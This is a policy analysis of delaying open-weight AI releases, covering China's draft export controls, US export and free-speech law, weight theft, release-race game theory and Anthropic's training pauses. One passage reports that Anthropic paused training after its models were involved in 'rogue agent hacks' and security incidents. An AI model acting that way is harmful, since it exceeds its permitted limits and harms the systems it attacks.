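Stricter rules had seemed possible in the summer. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The talks began in June 2026 and were led by the commerce ministry, with the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Nothing had been decided, but Gradient Flow advised businesses that depended on a Chinese open model to keep a backup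 provider.

The government chose something close to the lightest option for open releases, and companies seem to have influenced the result. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the draft reflected many of the concerns companies had raised. They also said that officials had kept adjusting some AI controls as the industry progressed. The companies now wanted clearer guidance on how to comply.

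The attempted sale of Manus, which makes an AI agent, had also made the government worry that a foreign company would acquire technology developed in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was off. Rong credits the case with pushing forward China's export controls on AI, though it did not involve the misuse of published weights.

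### A filing duty with a power in reserve

China currently requires developers to file information with the government before they export a model, but the announcement sets no waiting period for officials to examine it. A company could apparently register in the morning and publish in the afternoon, so officials would have to act within hours to prevent a release they thought dangerous.

A licensing system would give the Chinese government more power, even if it normally approved every open release. It could stop issuing licences automatically, or move a technology from the restricted list to the prohibited list. Because developers would already be applying before each release, the government could introduce a waiting period without building a new system.

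A small change to the rules, requiring ten working days between an application and publication, would give officials a fixed time to examine the model. It would also give defenders a short warning if the government announced the application, though ten days would be too short for most repairs. The wait would help only if officials received evidence about what the model could do, which is not the main information applicants provide on the current registration form.

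Foreign users can't tell from the draft when the government would refuse a licence. The draft doesn't set a level of danger at which the government must do so, while some developers' safety policies include thresholds of this kind. A foreign company that relies on Chinese open models therefore faces a risk that is hard to plan for, although nothing suggests that the government has blocked a release so far.

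### Safety or keeping technology in China

The ministry gives safety as one of its main reasons, and some of the draft's entries fit a policy for preventing misuse. Its spokesperson warned that AI which writes and alters malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, and that "non-state actors" might get hold of it. The draft would prohibit exports of that technology and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that it would also prohibit companies from exporting technology for genetically modifying dangerous microbes or strengthening their traits.

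Other parts of the draft fit industrial policy better. The same list covers the manufacture of advanced solar cells and platforms for developing gene therapies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who want to prevent "the outflow of core technologies" and to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese advances. The registration duty applies when ownership, usage rights or control of a company passes abroad, much as would have happened in the sale of Manus.

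The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, and it can make sense for safety too, since an old model adds little risk when better ones are public. But a technology that helps people make pathogens can remain dangerous long after it stops being advanced.

Neither aim explains why open releases get the easiest treatment. Publishing weights gives them to foreign rivals and criminals, while a licence to one foreign company would at least have a known recipient. The most likely explanation is that the government values its companies' lead in open models more than the control it would gain by restricting their release. People's Daily boasts of 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models and reports that Chinese models had led weekly use on OpenRouter for 29 weeks in a row.

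Yuyuan Tantian also argues that openness helps safety. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so published weights let many more researchers and governments look for dangers and reproduce each other's findings. This is true, but if they find a serious danger after an open release, the developer can't withdraw the model.

How officials interpret the entry on malicious code matters a great deal for open models that are good at hacking. If the entry covers only purpose-built tools, Z.ai could publish a stronger successor to GLM-5.3 with an automatic licence. If it also covers general-purpose models that can write malicious code, Z.ai couldn't publish the weights at all, because companies can't get a licence for a prohibited technology.

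## Enforcing a delay

A waiting period is much easier to enforce before the weights are published, while they are still on servers the developer controls or has approved. A July 2026 essay, *Responsibility follows control*, proposes applying each rule to whoever controls the part it covers. Cars are regulated this way, with manufacturers certifying the vehicle and drivers passing a test. This approach gives five places to enforce a delay.

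| Enforcement point | What it can reach | What it can't reach | Once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before upload | Every authorised copy | Foreign developers, and models no official knows about | Officials can only punish |
| Hosting sites | The main download pages | File-sharing networks, foreign sites, altered copies | Removal slows casual users |
| Cloud providers | Models too large for most people's own machines | Small models, foreign data centres | Providers can still refuse to run the model |
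| Government buyers | Developers that want public contracts | Developers that don't | Agencies can still refuse to buy |
| Courts, after harm | Developers with assets in the country | Harm that nobody can trace to the model | Damages compensate victims but recall nothing |

Hosting sites could help if they knew which files to refuse. On the day the waiting period starts, a developer could give them a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so the check would catch accidents and careless copying but not deliberate evasion.

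Taking a model down after release achieves less. People downloaded GLM-5.3's weights more than 94,000 times in about five days. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate users, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw copyright infringement even though some people get away with it, and that a ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies don't go. A ban might therefore deter some opportunists, but it would do little to stop a state agency.

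Cloud providers have the most influence after a release if the model is very large. Few people own enough accelerators to run Kimi K3, so most would have to rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) already requires data centres to do "robust due diligence" on who owns the companies that use advanced chips abroad. That rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on rented chips. To enforce a waiting period, providers would also have to check which model each customer was running, which is far more intrusive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that better algorithms let developers get more from less computing power, so this control also weakens over time.

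Government purchasing works more slowly. An agency could, for example, refuse to buy from any developer that had broken a waiting period in the past two years. MacCarthy suggests a broader version that would require every model, foreign or American, to follow US safety protocols to enter the US market. This could influence a Chinese developer that sells hosted access to American businesses, but not one that gives its weights away and wants no American customers.

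Courts act last, after someone has been harmed. *Responsibility follows control* notes that in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk person who later hurts someone. A victim might similarly argue that a developer published a model it knew to be dangerous, and the developer's breach of a written waiting period would be useful evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the developer of an open model, unlike a bartender, never sees the user. The victim would also have to show that the attacker used this model and couldn't have done the same with another.

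### Export law and published weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting commercial technology. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), the rules do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is publicly available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, according to *Publicly Available*, a guide to the rules from the research laboratory SLAC.

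This exemption makes export law a poor tool for delaying an open release. A developer may need an export licence to give unpublished weights to one foreign laboratory, but publishing the weights takes them outside the rules. China's draft, by contrast, counts publication as an export.

The US could narrow its exemption, as it has done for guns. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) includes a 2020 exception that keeps certain files for making firearms under control even after someone has posted them online. Officials could write a similar exception for weights above a danger threshold. This would give them power over the first upload, but enforcing it against later copies would be as hard as enforcing any other ban.

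The Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created the first export category for model weights, covering models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the category excluded published weights, although a model's licence terms could affect whether it counted as published. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control, much as each release loosens a marginal-risk rule.

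The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The government had never enforced it. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the US opposed export controls on open-weight models.

Ten months later, the government used export law against a hosted model. Its order of 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful. The rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The letter also relied on a provision about military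 intelligence in a few named countries, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

The same analysis suggests that the government would have a stronger legal case for restricting the weights themselves, because handing them over probably counts as releasing technology. Commerce might therefore be able to stop a company from sending unpublished weights to a foreign partner. It is less clear whether Commerce could use such a letter to stop the company from posting them publicly, since the company could argue that the exemption for published technology protects the upload. No court is known to have decided this.

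Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada argued that the order exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while comparable models were available elsewhere. Lawfare notes that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. But Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards before the government lifted the order, so officials may have got part of what they wanted.

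Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is somewhat more hopeful. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and concludes that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

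The most promising chokepoints for enforcing a waiting period are probably the transfer of weights before publication and the supply of computing power afterwards. Export law can control little between those two points. Because it regulates who abroad gets a technology, it also does little about an American criminal who downloads the weights. Just Security makes this point and adds that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them, "destroying the core of open access".

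### Free speech and prior restraint

An American law that made developers wait would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance rather than penalize it afterwards. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examines two policies that might count as prior restraints. Research classification would make certain AI research secret, and approval regulation would require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

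Classification faces the harder legal test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. To win such a case, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark thinks a restraint on AI research would pass this test only with hard evidence of danger, which the government may not have until someone has used the model to do harm.

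The government once met the standard in a lower court. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article said to explain how to build a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published a letter on the subject, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on whether the order was right. Even a successful order may therefore last only until someone else publishes.

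Approval regulation is easier to defend because it sets out a process for getting permission. Mark lists four safeguards that courts look for in a licensing scheme for speech:

- The standards for approval are clear.
- The decision comes promptly.
- The applicant can ask a court to review it.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

The fourth requirement conflicts with many proposals to keep weights private until the developer shows that release is safe. A company can impose that condition on itself, but a law that did so would put the burden of proof on the speaker. A law that also treated a missed deadline as an automatic refusal would conflict with the second requirement too.

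These safeguards may be unnecessary if the rule is "content-neutral", meaning that it regulates when or how people communicate rather than what they communicate. Courts then ask only whether the rule is substantially related to an important government interest. A rule that depends on content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that few laws meet.

A ninety-day wait for every model above a certain size may be easier to defend in court than a wait that begins when a model gives good answers about biological weapons. The size rule looks fairly neutral, whereas the other rule looks less neutral because it depends on what the model can write. However, size is a poor measure of danger, and a trigger based on those answers fits the danger better.

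Mark thinks a biological trigger could still survive a legal challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert help to designated terrorist groups, even when that help was training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. That helps the legal case for a rule about open weights, since the harm may come long after the release.

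All this assumes that publishing weights is speech. A written article conveys ideas from one person to another, but weights are trillions of numbers that a computer runs, and nobody learns anything by reading them. Mark compares weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine executes, rather than to source code, which programmers write and read. In *Bernstein*, a 1999 case about encryption, a federal appeals court protected source code but declined to extend this protection to object code. Rozenshtein similarly describes weights as mainly "machine-readable instructions" in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

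Others disagree. One essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and that they should get the strictest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between, accepting that weights may have some constitutional protection but arguing that a model's answers are not well understood as messages from one human to another.

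The comparison with object code seems stronger for a rule that delays only the weights, because the developer could still publish a paper explaining how the model works and the public could still use a hosted version. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software is speech. Mark's paper came from a mentored research project, and its publisher calls it a starting point and not "the final word". In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the speech question to be settled. For a waiting period, that would mean a published threshold, a short deadline for the decision and quick review by a judge.

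### The safe harbour

A government can avoid some of these problems by rewarding developers for following a release schedule instead of punishing those that don't. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, starts from the leading labs' request that Congress give them a safe harbour from antitrust law. This would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without risking a lawsuit for colluding.

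Under the proposal, a lab that claimed this antitrust protection would commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. In return, the lab could work with its rivals on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. The protection would cover only antitrust law, so someone harmed by a published model could still sue.

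Gupta, Fuller and Speer want to give developers an American alternative to Chinese open models, and they don't propose a minimum wait. Their plan could still enforce a delay, since a model judged dangerous in the evaluation would be held back. The schedule would also limit the delay by preventing a lab from withholding a safe model for years to protect its subscription revenue. A legislator could add a fixed wait between the evaluation and the scheduled release.

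The cost to a lab may be modest if the open versions are older or weaker than its best model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that free substitutes pose little threat to a company whose customers keep paying for the strongest capabilities. But the proposal gives labs' fear of distillation as one reason they don't publish even their old models.

If a company expected to earn an extra $30 million by publishing a model 70 days early, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking a published framework wouldn't stop it. A $40 million fine might, because it would exceed the gain and an early release is public, so easy to detect. The company's best hope of avoiding the fine would be to argue that the rule didn't cover its model.

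Liability is less predictable. If the early release causes $200 million of damage but victims can trace only $10 million of it to the model, the company pays that amount and still profits from releasing early. In a catastrophe, the damage might exceed everything the company owns, so the most it could lose in a lawsuit would be less than the harm.

A safe harbour avoids the problem of proof, since the government can withdraw the protection when a lab breaks the terms. But it influences only labs that value the protection. A lab could decline the deal and publish nothing, and a foreign developer with no interest in cooperating with American labs would have little to lose. A fine is still necessary for a company that would rather publish early than keep the protection.

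### Theft during the wait

If someone steals the weights during the waiting period, the delay ends only for the thief. Defenders who don't know about the theft may carry on as though they had the rest of the period to prepare. In this respect a quiet theft is worse than a public leak, because after a leak everyone at least knows to hurry.

Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of how much security matters. If poor security gives sophisticated attackers an additional way to get the model, at an average rate of one theft a year, the baseline chance of success falls from 60% to 50% for a six-month window and from 42% to 37% for a 90-day one. A longer wait gives both defenders and thieves more time, so a developer that asks for an extension should have to show that its security can protect the model until the extension ends.

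The simplest precaution is to keep few copies of the model's weights. Defenders with early access can use a hosted version, and outside testers can work on the developer's own machines. If a tester needs the weights, for instance to retrain the model, the developer can lend a secured computer with no internet connection.

Large models are also slow to steal over a network. If a developer limited unexplained outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 140 days to copy a 1.4-terabyte model like Kimi K3. The limit wouldn't stop an employee with a portable drive, and a thief could copy a model a tenth of that size in two weeks.

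Regulators have shown some interest in weight security. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set strict conditions for storing the most advanced American models' weights abroad, but the rule was dropped. A waiting-period law could revive the idea by starting the waiting period only after an outside inspector had checked how the developer stores the weights.

### A leak on day 20

Suppose a developer is 20 days into a 90-day wait before releasing a model with strong hacking skills, and an employee of an outside testing laboratory posts the weights on a file-sharing network. In Commey's baseline, the leak cuts the defenders' chance of finishing before attackers from 42% to 12%.

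The developer should warn people in the order in which they can do something useful.

| When | Who must be told | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | The developer's security team and every tester with a copy | Confirm the leak, lock down other copies and save the access records |
| Day 20 | The regulator, the national cybersecurity agency, early defenders and makers of unrepaired software | Bring forward patches and set up temporary protections |
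| Day 21 | Hosting sites and cloud providers | Remove copies and refuse to serve the model |
| Day 22 | The public | Install updates and restrict exposed services |

Existing reporting deadlines are too slow for this. California's deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall on day 35, and New York's on day 23. A leak that hasn't hurt anyone yet might not count as a critical incident under either law. A waiting-period rule should therefore require notice of any suspected theft or leak within 24 hours.

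After a leak, the developer has to decide whether to keep waiting. If thousands of people already have the weights, delaying the official release mainly holds back defenders who won't use a stolen copy. The developer can help them quickly by opening the hosted version to every vetted security team. Officially publishing the weights would spread access further, because legitimate companies would host the model and others would make smaller versions that run on cheaper machines. If the leaked copy is hard to find or needs a data centre to run, waiting the remaining 70 days may still protect people from opportunists.

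A leak shouldn't end the legal wait automatically. If it did, a developer impatient to publish would have less reason to guard the weights, and might even welcome a leak. The outside reviewer should decide whether continuing the wait would protect anyone. If the reviewer allows an early release, the developer should still be penalized for any security failures that contributed to the leak.

Deterring leaks depends on identifying who was responsible. A developer can give each tester a copy with tiny, harmless differences in the weights, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source. Further training might blur those differences, but many leakers won't know about them. The testing laboratory could lose its access and pay a penalty set in its contract, and the employee who leaked the file could face prosecution.

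The developer also needs a reason to report a theft. If the penalty is the same whether it reports the theft on the first day or hides it for a month, it may gamble that nobody will find out. A regulator could set a moderate fine for weak security and a much larger one for concealing a theft, because concealment leaves defenders preparing for the planned release date when the thieves already have the model.

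## Keeping a delay when rivals may publish first

Suppose a developer finishes an open-weight model that is unusually good at hacking and promises to keep the weights private for twelve months. A rival will probably publish a comparable model after four to seven months, the lag AISI measured for hacking. Once the rival's weights are public, attackers can get comparable hacking ability by downloading them, and the developer's delay no longer prevents this.

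The effective delay is the shorter of the promised wait and the time until the first comparable release.

| First comparable release | Effective delay | Promised wait still to run | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 57% |
| After 7 months | 7 months | 5 months | 77% |
| None within the year | 12 months | None | 92% |

The last column uses Commey's baseline assumption about how fast defenders work and leaves out theft and every other route to a substitute.

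If a developer waits the full twelve months even after a rival publishes, the last five to eight months add little protection. Meanwhile, people who want an open model build on the rival's. Moonshot published Kimi K3's successor after 100 days, and at that pace the rival would release one or two newer models before the twelve months ended.

The rest of the wait is still useful if the rival's model isn't a full substitute. The rival's model may be too large for most opportunists to run, or good at finding flaws but unable to carry out a whole attack. Commey recommends reopening a release decision when new foreign weights appear, and this is safer than ending the wait automatically.

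The developer could also promise a shorter wait. If it expects a rival to publish after four to seven months, a four-month wait will probably protect people for its whole length.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, calculate how long a defender-first window should last. In their scenario, a lab commits to a window, then a defender and an attacker race over the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker needs only a working exploit, and can sometimes work one out from the patch. If both sides get a better model at the same time, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps. In the calculation, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely reduces the defender's losses.

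For Mythos Preview, the best window is 24 weeks, which brings the frequency back down to 0.27. This assumes that the attacker stays one model generation behind until the lab releases the model. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. If a rival published after four months, the last seven weeks of waiting would still burden the lab, but the attacker would no longer be a generation behind. The 24-week figure is for a case with two flaws. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks, which would end before the rival published.

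These lengths are rough. They depend on an assumed loss from delay, and assuming a larger loss shortens the best window. The success rates for each step came from a single AI model, GPT-5.1, playing five security specialists.

### When waiting is stable

The rival may be facing the same decision. Suppose two open developers, A and B, have finished comparable models, and each can publish now or wait until defenders are ready. The models' users are worth 10 in total to the developers. If A and B publish at the same time, they get 5 each, but if one publishes first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Waiting reduces a developer's payoff by 1 because its income is delayed. Publishing early reduces its payoff by *h* through blame and legal liability, or by *h*/2 if both publish early.

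| What they do | Payoffs if *h* = 3 | Payoffs if *h* = 6 | Payoffs if *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| A publishes early, B waits | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
| Both publish early | 3.5 each | 2 each | 0 each |

When *h* is 3, A does better by publishing than by waiting, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B waits, and 3.5 instead of 1 if B publishes. B is in the same position, so both publish and each gets 3.5, although each would have got 4 if both had waited. When *h* is 10, both do better by waiting.

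The middle case, where *h* is 6, is the most interesting for policy. A wants to wait if it trusts B to wait and to publish otherwise, so it can be stable for both to wait or for both to publish. With these payoffs, waiting is stable once *h* reaches 4, and it is the only stable outcome above 8. Between 4 and 8, the developers mainly need a reason to trust each other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges in a game between safe and unsafe development, where an unsafe player may lose everything. Only unsafe play is stable when the chance of that loss is below about 51%, and only safe play is stable when it is above about 92%. The thresholds are so high because an unsafe player facing a safe one receives a payoff of 121.6 if nothing goes wrong, while the safe player receives 5.4. If falling behind drives real developers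 to unsafe development the way the title describes, the ones already trailing will be the hardest to persuade to wait.

A rival's quick response can also make waiting stable. Suppose B has its release ready and can publish a day after A. A's one-day lead might be worth only 0.2. With *h* at 3, half the blame is 1.5, so A would get 5.2 − 1.5 = 3.7 by publishing first, which is less than the 4 it gets by waiting. This effect disappears if B needs months to prepare.

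The game starts with two finished models, but developers often decide about openness earlier. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats openness as a choice developers make during the research race, while they are still developing their models. Publishing weights can win users, but it can also help a rival's research. A leader therefore has an extra reason to wait, because it gives away more by publishing than a developer that is behind.

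Early openness might even slow a race if every lab practised it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a case in which all labs publish their capability findings immediately and so work from the same frontier. In that case, no lab can win by racing, and each takes account of all the danger its research adds. If labs keep their research private, the incentive to hurry returns. Developers could publish their methods during a waiting period while keeping the weights private, but those methods might help a rival finish its own model sooner, which would shorten the effective delay.

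### Anthropic's six-week postponement

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, slowed down alone by postponing the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its weights. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

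Some coverage confused the training delay with a delayed release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a pause in the release of the latest model, while the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) is correct. Anthropic also held back releases as a separate measure. Amodei wrote that it had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, but the passage CyberScoop quotes gives no number of weeks.

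This was not the first such pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after its models were involved in security incidents. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company had held Mythos back for four months.

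The November delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. But one day's share price is weak evidence of how the delay will affect Anthropic in the long term, and the company also gave up some work on advancing its models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it was moving more than 100 technical employees from that work to projects such as alignment.

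An open developer's position differs mainly because Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale throughout the delay, and customers kept paying for a service that nobody else could copy from public weights. A developer that earns its influence by having the best weights available loses that influence as soon as a rival publishes better ones, and users can often switch between free models easily. Anthropic also postponed a model it hadn't begun to train, whereas an open developer in a waiting period has already paid for a finished model that is getting older.

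Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta fall between the two. They publish weights but also sell hosted access, and during a short wait each is the only company that can host its new model. A wait of a few weeks is probably easier for them than for a developer with no hosting business, but none of them could count on being able to wait a year.

Anthropic doesn't treat its example as a substitute for agreement. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company thinks a pause by one lab would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation it wants. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped too. Amodei still expects good practices to spread as companies compete for staff and customers. He calls this effect the "Race to the Top" and thinks it is strongest when the company setting the example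 is ahead. American open developers are well behind, so the effect gives them little leverage.

### Remedies for the commitment problem

A delay in open release is easier to verify than a pause in training, because a company can train a model in secret but can't publish one for everybody to download without being noticed. It is harder to check whether the delay should have applied to a particular model.

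| Remedy | How others would see a breach | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that binds only if others sign | A signatory's weights appear before the agreed date | A signatory understates a model's abilities so that the promise doesn't apply |
| Third-party custody of the decision | Weights appear without the custodian's published approval | The developer gives the custodian misleading test results |
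| Public notice before any exception | The release comes too soon after the notice, or with no notice | A private transfer of the weights to a partner |
| Common national rules | The regulator compares the filing date with the publication date | A company releases through an affiliate abroad |
| Agreement between the US and China | Either government finds the other's companies publishing early | A government quietly tells its companies that it won't punish them |

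Developers who fear waiting alone could make a conditional promise to hold any model above a threshold for ninety days. The promise would take effect only once every company likely to publish a comparable model had signed. If one of them published early, the others could ask for an early review. By contrast, the competition clause in OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI adjust its own safeguards after a rival's release. Even with a conditional promise, a single capable developer outside the group can make the wait pointless by publishing a comparable model.

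Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay releases may look like a cartel. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a release race in which competing companies release more often than a cartel maximizing their joint profit would, because each release takes business from rivals. A planner concerned with the total economic benefit would have them release even more often. Companies could therefore raise their profits by agreeing to wait, while claiming to protect the public. The antitrust safe harbour that Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose could protect agreements that are really meant to do so.

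If a third-party custodian decides when a model's weights are released, the company's managers can't cancel the wait when a rival's launch makes them nervous. The developer would still need a copy of the weights to run its hosted service, so it could release them without approval. A contract could require it to pay a large sum if it did. The custodian also needs the power to end a wait that no longer protects anyone, or companies will be reluctant to hand over the decision.

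Public notice is the least burdensome remedy. If developer A must give thirty days' notice before using an exception to the delay, its rival B can prepare to publish on the same day, so A gains much less by publishing early. Defenders also learn that they need to hurry. The notice might set off a rush if B had been planning to wait, so the exception should depend on a stated reason that an outsider can reject. As with a waiting period that starts at announcement, the notice should count only once the weights are final.

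National rules can make early publication expensive, which raises *h* for every company in the country. Developers also don't have to rely on trust that domestic rivals will wait. But national rules don't prevent foreign releases, and the most capable open models in this period came mainly from China. A wait of more than a few months therefore probably requires some form of Chinese participation.

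### What the United States and China have agreed

The Trump–Xi summit in Washington in late September 2026 produced no reported agreement on open weights or on when companies may release them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

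The Trump-Xi summit started a regular dialogue on AI, but ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that it left the competition over technology unresolved. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that the United States and China share a risk from AI but that their rivalry could hinder cooperation on it.

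The incident channel could still be useful during a waiting period. If weights leaked from a Chinese developer, Beijing could warn Washington before attackers used them, and Washington could do the same if an American developer had a leak. But agreeing to warn each other about leaks is a much weaker commitment than promising not to publish for ninety days.

A modest first agreement between the US and China could require, say, thirty days between filing and publication for models above a shared danger threshold. China already has a registration system and a draft licensing rule for large open models, and the US could create a matching filing requirement. Either government could detect an early release by downloading the model. Agreeing on the threshold would be harder, since each government would have to trust the tests or let the other's experts repeat them.

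Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that such a deal would be easier if the United States and China both had leading open models, because their commitments would then be comparable. If the United States had no open model capable enough for the rules to cover, China might see an American proposal as an excuse to weaken Chinese industry. The argument is persuasive about negotiations, but building up American open models first would also increase the number of developers that could break the agreement.

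### Whether American delay gives the market to China

Hedlin also warns that abandoning open-weight models would leave the global market to China and spread Chinese models with weaker safeguards. R Street's *Model Panic* attributes lost ground to fear of open models, and points out that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models while no American law required a delay. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model on 3 December was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. The Manhattan Institute attributes much of the preference for Chinese models to their price and to irregular American open releases, which developers cannot plan around. A waiting period with a published end date would be easier to plan around than the current practice.

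However, a ninety-day wait for every American open model would roughly double that 84-day difference. Most of the added delay would be pointless, because a Chinese model with the same abilities would already be public. Exempting models no more dangerous than existing open ones would avoid this.

The hard case is an American open model that is ahead of Chinese ones in a dangerous ability. A ninety-day wait would use up a three-month lead, and the developer may lose customers who would have built products on its model and kept using it. The claim about losing the market is strongest for a wait that binds only American companies and lasts about as long as their lead. It is much weaker for a wait of a few weeks, and Hedlin argues mainly against prohibition rather than waiting periods.

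Under Hedlin's proposed remedy, the government would promise to buy open models that met performance and safety criteria, and would pay on delivery. If completing a short waiting period were one of the criteria, the payment would make up for some of the income lost by waiting. In the game with *h* at 3, a payment of slightly more than 1 to each developer that waits would make mutual waiting stable.

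### Lengthening the lag instead

Governments can also try to slow rivals down. In the July reply that Anthropic published, Amodei called for ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, acting against smuggling, and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation. He argued that China can't build stronger models than the US without American chips, but that distillation can bring it to within a few months of the American frontier.

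If such limits worked, they would lengthen the effective delay without anyone promising to wait. If they doubled the rival's expected arrival time from 4–7 months to 8–14 months, the twelve-month promise in the opening example would delay release by at least eight months, and defenders working at Commey's baseline rate would have at least an 81% chance of finishing. The doubling is illustrative, because nobody has shown how many months a given limit would add.

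Commey notes that chip limits may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained. They also don't restrict open developers in America and allied countries, one of which could publish first.

Limits on distillation could work sooner, since a provider can block suspicious accounts on a model it already offers. But developers often use a waiting period to offer the model to the public as a hosted service while they hold back the weights, and rivals can then distil it. Rivals can copy far less during a defender-first window, when only a small number of vetted users have access. Constantin reports that Anthropic has turned away companies controlled from China, though a company may still get access through an intermediary.

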